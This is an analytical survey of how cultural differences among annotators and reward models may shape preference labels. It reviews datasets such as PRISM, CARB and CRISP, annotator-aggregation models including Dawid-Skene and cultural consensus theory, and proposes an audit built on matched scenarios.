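A developer who suspects a bias might look for it in published tests of how AI models handle culture. Some cover values, such as how much respect authority deserves. Others cover norms, such as how a guest should behave at a funeral in Thailand. In a few, the model has to explain why somebody acted as they did, and only these bear directly on whether the refused job looks like a mistake or a genuine preference. A model could give answers that rank family highly, and correctly state that many Indian parents expect a say in their children's careers, without inferring anything about what this user wanted.

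### Ratings linked to countries

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links ratings of AI responses to the raters' countries. Participants chatted with language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored the replies. A survey recorded their age, gender, country of birth and country of residence. One participant from Mexico asked whether Israel could use nuclear bombs in Gaza. They gave 79 to a reply saying Israel had never used nuclear weapons, and 60 to one that declined to encourage harmful actions.

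The scores show which reply this participant preferred, but not why. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *EVALUESTEER* that PRISM doesn't specify people's values or tastes in style in a way that lets researchers isolate the reason for a choice. Unlike ordinary annotators, PRISM participants rated replies to their own messages. They knew what they wanted, so they didn't have to work out whether somebody else had made a mistake.

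*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to adapt two existing reward models to seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers turned participants' scores into pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and set some participants aside for testing. The table shows how often the reward models gave the preferred response the higher score, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would give 50%.

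| Reward model | Before training on the country | After ordinary training on the country's labels | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

Training on a country's labels improved the OpenAssistant model by 3.6 points and the larger Tülu 3 model by only 0.3. Oh and colleagues don't compare the Chilean model, for example, with one trained on the same amount of PRISM data from another country, so these gains may come from training on PRISM's conversations and have little to do with nationality. The pairs that the new method emphasised often differed in tone, style or depth of explanation.

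The new method is more relevant to the question of mistakes than its results are, because it has to decide which of a country's labels to trust. It compares each label with the scores of a general reward model, which Oh and colleagues call the global model. In its simplest form, the weight of a label is:

weight = e^(c − r), up to a maximum of 1

Here c is the global model's score for the response the participant chose, and r is its score for the one they rejected. A label that agrees with the global model gets full weight. If the global model scored the chosen response one point lower than the rejected one, the label gets 37% of full weight, and if two points lower, 14%. Oh and colleagues reason that the more strongly a label contradicts the global model, the more likely it is to be noise or error.

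Suppose the global model scores B, the letter of refusal, two points above A, but 90% of the annotators in one country choose A. Under ordinary training, the best-fitting gap would be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2 points in favour of A. The weights reduce it to 0.2, so the country's preference almost disappears. Yet agreement this strong is unlikely to come from careless labelling. Another version of the method first discards labels that agree with the global model. Here, that would remove the 10% of labels that favour B, and the reward model would be trained as if all the country's annotators had chosen A.

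Oh and colleagues say they don't assume the global model is right, and that disagreement with it is a convenient measure that may not capture authentic cultural values. They also warn that a model trained on the Chilean labels may not predict what people in Chile would prefer in Spanish, because PRISM's data are in English.

### Knowing what is appropriate

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language. Their test, CARB, has four parts, which cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language, including idioms. Each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones. The researchers produced the good response by giving a language model accurate reference material about the culture, and the bad ones by deliberately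 supplying material that didn't match. A reward model succeeds if it scores the good response highest, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

The best performer, a general language model from the Qwen family used as a judge, succeeded 76.5% of the time, ranging from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. The best model built only to output scores succeeded 73.0% of the time. Reward models did best on safety and worst on values.

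Reward models also gave different scores to the same answer in different languages. The researchers took 100 prompts per language from the knowledge part of CARB, kept each prompt in its original language and translated the responses into the other languages. A reward model that judged only content would score every version alike. How much the scores varied depended on the model and the language of the prompt, and two models favoured English. A developer who compared Korean labels on Korean responses with American labels on English ones could therefore mistake an effect of language for a cultural tilt.

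In another experiment, the researchers changed either the cultural content of a response or only its surface, such as by rewording it or removing the name of the culture. The better reward models' scores changed mainly with the content, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the surface. A weaker model might therefore score a letter about "respecting my parents' wishes" differently from one about "listening to my family", even if both writers declined the same job for the same reason.

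CARB tests knowledge and values, and none of its four parts is about explaining behaviour. But its results suggest that a reward model's weaknesses in cultural awareness can carry over to the language model it is used to train. The researchers used 17 different reward models to train the same language model. Reward models with higher CARB scores produced language models that did better on separate cultural tests. Differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those results, compared with less than 10% for scores on a general multilingual test. The 17 reward models differed in many ways, so this doesn't prove that cultural awareness caused the improvement.

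*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of the refused job, because its questions describe a social situation in which a character has to decide what to do, without stating the norm that applies. The researchers collected 1,636 norms and used language models to turn them into 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures. They reserved 222 questions for a test called NormCompass.

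The training preferences came from an automatic evaluator rather than human annotators. Several language models answered each question, and the evaluator scored each answer from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one. The evaluator agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (0.73 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

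Yuan and colleagues then had different reward models pick the best of 16 answers. On NormCompass, random picks averaged 3.60, the best general reward model's picks 3.83 and the CRISP model's picks 3.92, although the general model was more than 17 times as large as CRISP. This comparison favours CRISP because the same automatic evaluator supplied its training preferences and the test scores. But CRISP also came first on CultureForest, a test with its own scoring method. Its picks scored 60.2 there, compared with 56.9 for random picks, and all the general reward models did slightly worse than random.

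Training with a general reward model can also make a language model much worse. When Yuan and colleagues used one to train a small Qwen model, the model's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. When they used CRISP as the reward model instead, the score rose from 56.2 to 57.6. The two reward models were about the same size and the starting model was the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of reward model can matter a great deal.

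CRISP rewards acting on the relevant norm, which may not be what the person wants. Suppose the user comes from a place where people expect adults to follow their parents' advice about work. A reward model trained to favour that norm would probably choose B. It might do so even if the user had written that they rejected the norm and refused the job only because they were afraid of an argument. The refusal would then be a mistake, even though it was culturally appropriate.

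### The values that reward models favour

Ghate and colleagues examined whether reward models can adapt to a particular user's values. They based 18 value profiles on real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, authority and trust. They combined these with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or wordy, to create 288 imaginary users. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote responses that took opposite positions on a value, then rewrote them in different styles. The researchers tested six models on the resulting 165,888 comparisons.

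With no information about the user, the model that later did best chose the right response 42% of the time. With a full profile, including about 200 statements of the user's values, it did so roughly 75% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the researchers supplied only the relevant statements, though they had already removed conversations that GPT-4.1 got wrong under those conditions. The models could apply a value when it was pointed out to them, but often failed to find it among many others. A reward model scoring help with the refused job could likewise overlook a user's mention, somewhere in a long history, that they make every big decision with their parents.

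In some comparisons, one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style. When not told which mattered more, the models chose the response that matched the style 33 percentage points more often than the one that matched the values.

Without a profile, all six models tended to prefer responses that gave little importance to God and did not call for more respect for authority. This doesn't establish that they would urge the user to reconsider, because a model could give authority little weight and still infer that this user wants to please their parents. Each leaning also rests on responses to very few questions. Ghate and colleagues suggest that such leanings reflect both the text that models learn from and the people who label their training data, but they did not vary either, so their results can't show how much annotators contributed.

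### Explaining behaviour in Chinese and English

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave standard psychological measures to GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Some measured how far a person puts the group before the self (social orientation). Others measured whether a person focuses on individual objects and formal logic or on context (thinking style). Both models gave more group-minded and context-minded answers in Chinese than in English.

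One measure of thinking style was an attribution task, which Dolan (2026) describes in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. The models read short stories and rated how much personality and surroundings had caused a person's behaviour. They gave more weight to the situation in Chinese and to the person's disposition in English, which matches the usual difference between Chinese and American participants. The researchers told Dolan that their effects were generally medium to large. They also found that telling a model in English that it was "an average person born and living in China" made its answers more like those it gave in Chinese.

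Lu and colleagues tested two models, versions of GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, and ran each measure 100 times per model in each language. Repetition shows how consistently one model answers a few questions, but not whether other models or questions would give the same result. Lu and colleagues warn against assuming that other models behave the same way.

The attribution task also does not test whether people see a mistake. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), a press release about the research, gives the example of a colleague who makes a mistake. Two observers agree that it was a mistake, but one blames the colleague and the other blames the workload or unclear instructions.

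Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that these tendencies depend on particular models and task designs. They tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 stories for the attribution task, compared with 12 in the original. Models gave four ratings per story on a seven-point scale. Overall, prompt language made no significant difference (p = 0.25), but three models did rate the stories differently in Chinese. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher, while ERNIE's and GPT's were about 0.18 points lower.

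These results are good evidence that language affects some models more than others, but weaker evidence that it has no general effect on how models explain behaviour. The published table compares average ratings but does not make clear whether a higher average means a more situational explanation. If the four statements included both kinds of cause, a shift from one to the other could leave the average unchanged.

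Sun and Wang's instructions may also have hidden a difference between English and Chinese answers. They say they told the models to answer the attribution questions as an "average Chinese person", and a similar instruction had brought English answers closer to Chinese ones in the original study. They also found no significant difference with prompts that didn't assign a role, so the role is a less likely explanation. But their sample instructions also told models not to make assumptions about cultural background, and to give the middle rating if a story lacked detail. A model that followed those instructions would have little chance to show its usual assumptions about people. If such instructions can remove the effect, that also supports Sun and Wang's view that the effect is fragile.

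In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to images. They gave eight tasks to American and Chinese models in both languages, with 100 runs per model and language. For the attribution task, they described an employee who was always late and had GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 rate ten possible reasons from 1 to 7. They grouped the reasons into individual and collective causes.

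| Average rating | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Collective causes, both models | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Individual causes, both models | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Individual causes, ERNIE only | 4.66 | 4.84 |
| Individual causes, GPT-4o only | 4.70 | 4.65 |

The first two rows match the direction of the human findings, but the differences are small (d = 0.34 and 0.23). In the last two rows, the difference for individual causes came entirely from ERNIE, since GPT-4o's ratings did not change reliably. All the ratings concern a single story, so a slight difference in how the Chinese and English versions describe the employee could also have produced the gap.

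ERNIE rated both individual and collective causes higher than GPT-4o did. Hu and colleagues say that this contradicts the trade-off psychologists usually find in people. But Norenzayan and colleagues found almost no such trade-off among Koreans and Americans, so a model that rates both kinds of cause highly may be more like people than Hu and colleagues suppose.

Results on the other tasks were inconsistent. When asked to draw a landscape, the image models included more objects when prompted in Chinese than in English (10.7 against 8.9), as East Asian participants do. When asked to describe a picture, the language models mentioned fewer objects in Chinese than in English (10.1 against 10.9), the reverse of the human pattern. In a task about ideal feelings, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the same top rating in all 100 English runs. Hu and colleagues blame RLHF for making models sound relentlessly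 positive. This is plausible, but they did not test the same models before and after RLHF.

These results matter most to developers who use a language model instead of people to compare responses. Such a model might lean towards a different explanation of the refused job if the request were in Chinese, and its choices would then enter the training data. On present evidence, neither a model's country of origin nor the language of the prompt reliably predicts its answers, so a developer would have to test the particular model.

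### Blame, knowledge and pressure

None of these studies tested directly for a tilt. That would require training separate reward models on labels from annotators who explain behaviour differently, then comparing the models' scores on cases like the refused job. The closest in subject is Yu, Kong and colleagues' *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how language models judge responsibility and blame.

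The researchers varied five facts about the people in their stories: whether they meant to act, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader knows about the workers but picks their building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The models rated how responsible and how blameworthy each person was, choosing from "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

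Two of the five facts, the general's false belief and the pressure on the soldier, also matter for separating mistakes from preferences. A model that ignored either would probably misjudge a user who had misread a salary or given in to a threat.

Yu and colleagues put 7,639 such questions to 32 language models, in Chinese and English. Some of the stories came from real disputes described on Reddit. The models only partly agreed with human judgments, and larger models agreed more. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect facts about a story from a model's internal activity, such as whether a person in the story had known about the harm. They then altered that activity to strengthen or weaken the signal for a fact and checked whether the model's judgment changed. The classifiers detected some of the five facts, and the effects of those facts on the models' judgments matched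 what psychologists' theories predict for people.

Assigning blame is still different from identifying an error, and the artillery story includes what each person knew. The request about the refused job gives no such information, so a model has to estimate the probability that the user misunderstood something. That estimate depends on how rational the model assumes people are.

Two psychology experts made the human judgments and gave the same answer 86.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the experts agreed. This makes the correct answers more reliable, but it removes the disputed cases, where different ideas about human error would be most likely to show.

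## Telling annotator error from cultural difference

Yu and colleagues could drop every question on which their two experts disagreed, but a developer who did the same with preference labels would lose a lot of data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A developer who keeps the disputed pairs has to decide which labels to trust.

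If five annotators choose Response B for the refused job and a sixth chooses Response A, the label alone doesn't show whether the sixth made a mistake or genuinely prefers A.

Annotators who disagree often seem to hold considered views rather than to have made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of response pairs that annotators disagreed about, and judged that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as the length or complexity of a response, or an unclear request. But they inferred these causes themselves, and when three of them classified the same examples separately, they agreed only moderately (0.59 and 0.58 for the two datasets, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

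### Models that assume one true answer

The best-known statistical method for weighing unreliable labels comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. Their model assumes that every item has one true answer, and that each observer has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer when a particular answer is true. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies the key assumption that annotators' answers are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. Under this assumption, two annotators can agree more often than chance only because both their answers depend on the true one. The model cannot represent annotators who agree because they grew up with the same ideas about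 parents and careers.

The calculation can start by taking the majority's answer to each item as true. It then works out how often each annotator matched those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the annotators who matched most often, and repeats until the results stop changing. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this reliance on agreement between annotators as "a popularity contest for labels".

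In a small example of what happens to a minority, six annotators judge whether the users in 100 requests are making a mistake. Five share one view of when people make mistakes, and the sixth has another. The two views imply the same answer for 60 requests and opposite answers for the other 40, including the refused job. All six annotators are equally careful, and 95% of the time each gives the answer their own view implies.

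The model will treat the five annotators' answers as correct. The sixth annotator matches these answers 95% of the time on the 60 requests and 5% of the time on the other 40, or 59% overall. The simplest version of the model, called the one-coin model in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), gives each annotator a single accuracy, p, and weights their votes by ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.94 for each of the five and 0.36 for the sixth. The sixth annotator was as careful as the others but now has about an eighth of a colleague's influence, even on the 60 requests where the two views agree.

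Dawid and Skene's full model estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. If the sixth annotator saw a genuine preference in all 40 disputed requests, the model would estimate that this person often answers "preference" when the truth is "mistake". That describes the pattern more accurately but still counts it as error.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated the same problem on a larger scale. They created 150 annotators, put 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and gave the two groups opposite opinions on some of 500 items. Each item received five labels, some of them random. Dawid and Skene's model, three related models and a simple majority vote all recovered the majority's opinions well, but they recovered fewer of the minority's opinions as the share of divisive items rose.

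NUTMEG, the researchers' own model, estimates a separate true answer for each group. In a simulation with two groups, it recovered most of both groups' opinions, and its estimates of how reliable each annotator was correlated with the simulated values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a widely used model called MACE. The simulation favours NUTMEG because the researchers built it on the model's own assumption that each group has a single true opinion on every item. Results with real annotators, grouped by gender, age, race or education, were mixed. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than the alternatives did, but were not significantly better at predicting judgments of offensiveness.

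NUTMEG also needs enough labels from the minority. In the simulations, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the annotators. For a group that made up 10%, even 15 labels per item gave lower accuracy. Recruiting more annotators from a small group would be a cheaper way to learn what it thinks than hiring more annotators in the same proportions.

### What filters remove

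Developers often remove annotators altogether instead of only reducing their weight. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether this removes the right people. They needed data that still included known spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people had each judged 350 items for harmful language, and the original researchers had marked 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 online workers had answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were marked as spammers.

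Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator with MACE and two methods based on agreement, then removed the lowest scorers. The filters worked, at best, only when they removed the bottom 2% to 4% of annotators. When they removed more than about 5%, every method moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey of online workers, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

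The filters failed because they flag unusual answers, and most spammers' answers were not unusual. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. But someone who always clicks "No" will often agree with colleagues if "No" is the most common answer. In a preference task, an annotator who always picks the longer response could pass the filters in the same way, while one who thinks hard about each family and often disagrees could lose their job.

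These results come from two datasets, and the spammer labels are judgments that could be wrong. The results are still a good reason to look for evidence of annotator error other than disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues suggest recording how long people spend on the task, or including test questions with known answers. These questions would have to test for mistakes like the misread salary, which all careful annotators should notice whatever they think about parents.

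### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists had the same difficulty when they asked people about local beliefs, got conflicting answers and didn't know who was well informed. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed cultural consensus theory, which resembles marking an exam without the answer key. Like Dawid and Skene, they assume that one key exists and that people answer independently. They also assume that each person's knowledge is equally good on every question. They differ from Dawid and Skene in making a test for a common key central to the method, and they don't trust the results if the data fail it.

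Each person has a competence, d, which is the probability that they know the answer to a question and don't have to guess. On a yes-or-no question, two people i and j both know the answer with probability d_i × d_j, and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. If M is the share of questions on which they match:

M = d_i d_j + (1 − d_i d_j) / 2, which rearranges to 2M − 1 = d_i d_j

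The match rate between two annotators gives only the product of their competences, but with three annotators each competence can be calculated separately, without knowing any correct answers. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 match on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and 2 and 3 on 70%. The products are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two products that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so annotator 1's competence, d₁, is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for annotator 2 and 0.5 for annotator 3.

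Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who took a 40-question true-or-false quiz. The competences they calculated only from how often students' answers matched correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. When they weighted the answers by competence, they recovered the right answer to every question but one. They missed that one because most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, an error that no analysis of agreement could have corrected.

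To see how the check works, suppose there are again six annotators, but this time three in each group. Each has a competence of 0.9 on their own group's key, so they give the group's answer 95% of the time. The two keys agree on 60% of the requests.

Two annotators from the same group match on 90.5% of requests, so 2M − 1 is 0.81. Two from different groups match on 90.5% of the requests where their groups' keys agree and 9.5% of the rest, which is 58.1% overall, so 2M − 1 is about 0.16. If all the annotators shared one key, the matches within each group would imply that everyone had a competence of 0.9, and the product of competences for two people from different groups would also be 0.81. No set of competences can produce both 0.81 and 0.16, so the annotators do not share a key.

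With dozens of annotators, there are too many pairs to inspect individually, so researchers put the products in a table with a row and a column for each person and calculate its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue measures how much of the table a single set of competences can explain, and the second measures the strongest remaining pattern. Romney and colleagues accept a common key if the first eigenvalue is several times the second and everyone's estimated competence is positive. For the quiz, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

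The table below gives the eigenvalues for six annotators with a competence of 0.9, ignoring chance variation.

| Annotators | Requests on which the keys agree | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with one key | All | 4.86 | 0 |
| Three and three | 60% | 2.92 | 1.94 |
| Four and two | 60% | 3.36 | 1.50 |
| Three and three | 90% | 4.37 | 0.49 |

The check detects the split in the second and third rows. In the last row the first eigenvalue is nine times the second, so the data would pass even though the two halves of the pool disagree on one request in ten. A developer who mixed a few requests like the refused job into a large set of easy ones could conclude that all the annotators shared one answer key. It would be safer to run the check separately on requests about family, money or duty.

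The check also can't distinguish a lone dissenter from an inaccurate annotator. If five annotators share one answer key and the sixth has another, the matches between annotators still fit a single key perfectly, and the sixth gets a competence of 0.18. This corresponds to an accuracy of 59%, the same unfair figure as in Dawid and Skene's model. At least two annotators must hold the same unusual view for the data to show that it is shared.

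Real data sometimes fail the check. Romney and colleagues reanalysed interviews in which townspeople in Guatemala classified 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first pattern explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. But when 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. To test whether there were two cultures, the researchers analysed only the 12 people with positive scores, but these did not share an answer key either. A pool that fails the check may therefore have no common view, rather than two cultures.

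If there seem to be several answer keys, researchers can estimate each one. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of cultural consensus theory that allows this. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, so developers don't have to sort them by nationality first. A Kenyan and an American with similar ideas about family could be in the same group.

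A shared answer key is weaker evidence when it comes from language models than when it comes from people. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, asked ten models to answer the World Values Survey as people from ten countries would, and compared the models' consensus with that of real respondents. On questions about science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but their shared answers matched people's on only 36% to 48% of the questions. Five of the ten models belonged to the Qwen family, so some of their agreement may reflect a common origin. A developer who replaced six annotators with six models could find that the models share an answer key that no group of people holds.

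Finally, for the refused job, consensus theory recovers what the annotators believe about the user. They could all be wrong, as the students were about *Spartacus*.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

A developer can avoid penalising unpopular views by checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers. In the example with six annotators, the sixth would pass this test as easily as the others. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such checks and sort annotators' responses into four kinds, each needing different treatment.

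| Kind of response | How it could arise with the refused job | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view and picks A because the task demands an answer | Remove it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator thinks about the career today and chooses A, but would think about the parents tomorrow | Improve the question and treat the answer cautiously |
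| Measurement artefact | The annotator confuses the two responses | Fix the task or screen the annotator |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a view and would give it again | Use it, and preserve disagreement |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. A constructed preference carries some information because real considerations sway the annotator.

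Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Another person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words, which suggests careless reading the first time.

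The researchers examined only answers that had changed, so these proportions do not show that genuine preferences are rare. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of the content. They treated large swings in answers about a greeting as non-attitudes because they thought a greeting gave annotators nothing to have a preference about.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The same annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

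When researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect for a routine cleaning step, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. The filter also made the pool stricter, because the less consistent annotators tended to rate harm lower.

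Part of that link between consistency and strictness could come from the rating scale. Someone who rates almost every prompt between 90 and 100 has much less room to contradict themselves than someone who uses the whole scale. If so, a filter for consistency would favour people who see serious harm in almost every prompt, and could remove a more lenient minority who had thought about each case.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little about which people were inconsistent. This is some evidence that filtering out inconsistent people would not mainly remove one of the groups they measured, though they could not rule out small effects.

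### When groups answer different questions

An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will probably do so every time. Their answers will be consistent and reflect a genuine preference, but not about the thing the developer wanted to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that comparing an annotator's answers only with each other cannot detect this.

The word "mistake" has the same weakness. Suppose a developer asks annotators whether the user who refused the job is making a mistake. One annotator answers no, taking the question to be whether the user has misunderstood something, while another answers yes, taking it to be whether the user is acting unwisely. They might agree completely about the user's knowledge, wishes and prospects. If the first reading is common in one country and the second in another, the developer will record this difference in how people understand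 the question as a cultural difference in how they judge the refusal.

Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the property that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. A simple model of a rating shows what this requires:

rating = a + b × belief

If an annotator's rating is modeled as a + b × belief, where "belief" is how strongly the annotator thinks the user has misunderstood something, then a is the rating they would give with no such belief, and b is how much the rating rises as the belief grows. If b is near zero in one group, the question isn't measuring that belief in that group. If b is the same in both groups but a is higher in one, that group will give higher ratings even when both groups hold the same beliefs. Comparing the groups' average ratings is safe only if both a and b match.

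A developer can't observe beliefs, so testing for invariance takes several questions about the same belief. For example, annotators could say whether the user has the facts wrong, whether new information would change the user's mind, and whether the user is making a mistake. Researchers then use factor analysis to test whether the answers correlate in the same way in each group. If answers about "mistake" correlate with answers about facts in one country but with answers about selfishness in another, annotators in the two countries are using the word differently.

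Researchers can test for differential item functioning to find a question that works differently across groups. They match people from different groups who have similar scores on the other questions, then compare their answers to the suspect question. Suppose a developer takes Indian and American annotators who each saw a mistake in 10 of 20 other requests. If 35% of these Indians and 70% of these Americans see a mistake in the refused job, a general readiness to find fault can't explain the gap. It comes from something about this request or how each group reads it.

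The method can't identify what that something is. The Indian annotators might understand "mistake" more narrowly when a family is involved, or they might understand it as the Americans do and think the user chose well. The question would be at fault only in the first case. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria. An interviewer could ask what would have to be different about the user for the annotator to change their answer.

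Matching also fails when one group reads "mistake" more broadly in every request, because that group's scores on the other 20 will be higher too, and the matching will hide the difference. To avoid this, the developer needs some questions that both groups are known to read alike. The comparison also needs many people who have all judged the same requests, which preference datasets rarely provide. The four annotators for each of the Indian language groups in *Pluralis v0.1* would be far too few.

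Researchers have also separated errors from real disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. Ivey and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Weber-Genzel and others in which annotators explained their judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and annotators then evaluated the explanations. In the refused-job example, if an annotator reread their own explanation a week later and rejected it, that would be good evidence of an error. Collecting and reviewing explanations takes more work than recording a click, so a developer might reserve it for disputed pairs.

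### Translation and rating scales

Translating the question can change its meaning. The German word *Fehler* covers mistakes but also faults and defects, and the Chinese *cuò* can mean that an answer is incorrect or that a person is to blame. An annotator working in either language might hear more blame in the question than its English author intended. Researchers often check a translation by having someone else translate it back, but *Fehler* would come back as "mistake" and the translation would seem accurate.

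It would be safer to avoid the word "mistake" and ask "Does the user have any of the facts wrong?" or "Would the user later wish they had taken the job?" These questions are easier to translate and closer to what a developer needs to know. Bilingual annotators can help test whether a difference comes from the wording, if the developer randomly assigns them to one language or the other. If their answers vary with the language, nationality can't be the reason, but the wording may not be either, because a language may also bring to mind the habits of the people who speak it.

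People also differ in how they use a scale. Some choose the ends, others stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever statement they see. In the formula for ratings, favoring the ends increases b, and tending to agree increases a for statements such as "The user is making a mistake". Rewording half the statements so that agreement means the opposite reveals the tendency to agree.

Some developers discard weak preferences, so how annotators use the rating scale can affect whose labels are kept. Suppose two annotators both think B is clearly better than A. One gives B an 8 and A a 3, while the other, who avoids strong ratings, gives them a 6 and a 5. A developer who keeps only comparisons with a gap of at least two points will train on the first annotator's judgment and discard the second's. If cautious ratings are more common in one country, its annotators will have disproportionately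 little influence on the reward model. Asking everyone only to choose A or B avoids this problem but doesn't record their doubts.

Developers can instead standardise the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their usual spread. This makes the cautious annotator's gap comparable with the other annotator's. But it also gives everybody the same average, so if one annotator's average is high because they really do see more mistakes, standardising erases the difference the developer was looking for.

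Clear-cut cases can help separate the two explanations. The developer could ask all annotators to rate one user who clicked "decline" when they meant to click "accept", and another who turned down a job they had never wanted. If annotators from two countries rate both cases alike but still differ over the disputed job refusal, the difference is unlikely to come from how they use the scale.

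## How to test a reward model for the tilt

After separating careless labels from real disagreement, a developer can test whether the disagreement affects a reward model's scores. Nobody appears to have published an audit that tests this. The one proposed here combines methods that researchers have used for other purposes. The developer asks two pools of annotators about the same matched requests, trains a reward model on each pool's choices, and checks whether the two models differ more than chance would explain.

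### Writing matched scenarios

The refused job is a poor test on its own because annotators can choose between A and B for many reasons. A better test keeps the user's act and both responses word for word and changes one detail about the user.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to study bias. Its dataset contains about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, each labelled by whether the difference should affect the answer. The audit would instead vary the evidence about whether the user is making a mistake.

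| What changes | Turning down a job | Cancelling an operation | Lending savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Thinks the salary is half the figure in the offer | Thinks recovery takes a month, though the clinic's letter says two days | Thinks the loan is for rent, though the borrower's message says it is for a holiday |
| Impulse | Decided during an argument last night | Decided after watching a frightening film | Agreed at a party an hour ago |
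| Duty to others | Their parents object | Their mother needs them at home that week | The borrower is their brother |
| Stable taste | Has preferred outdoor work for ten years | Has had the same minor complaint for years and doesn't mind it | Has lent money to friends for years and enjoys it |
| Neutral detail | The offer came on a Tuesday | The clinic is on a main road | The bank has a blue logo |

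In the first row, the request should also make clear that the false belief is the reason for the decision. Nearly everyone should then see a mistake in the first row and a genuine preference in the fourth. If the pools disagree about those cases, they may have understood the task differently. Different ideas about human error are most likely to show in the impulse and duty cases. The neutral detail is a control, since Zhang and colleagues found with their CARB test that rewording alone can change a weaker reward model's scores.

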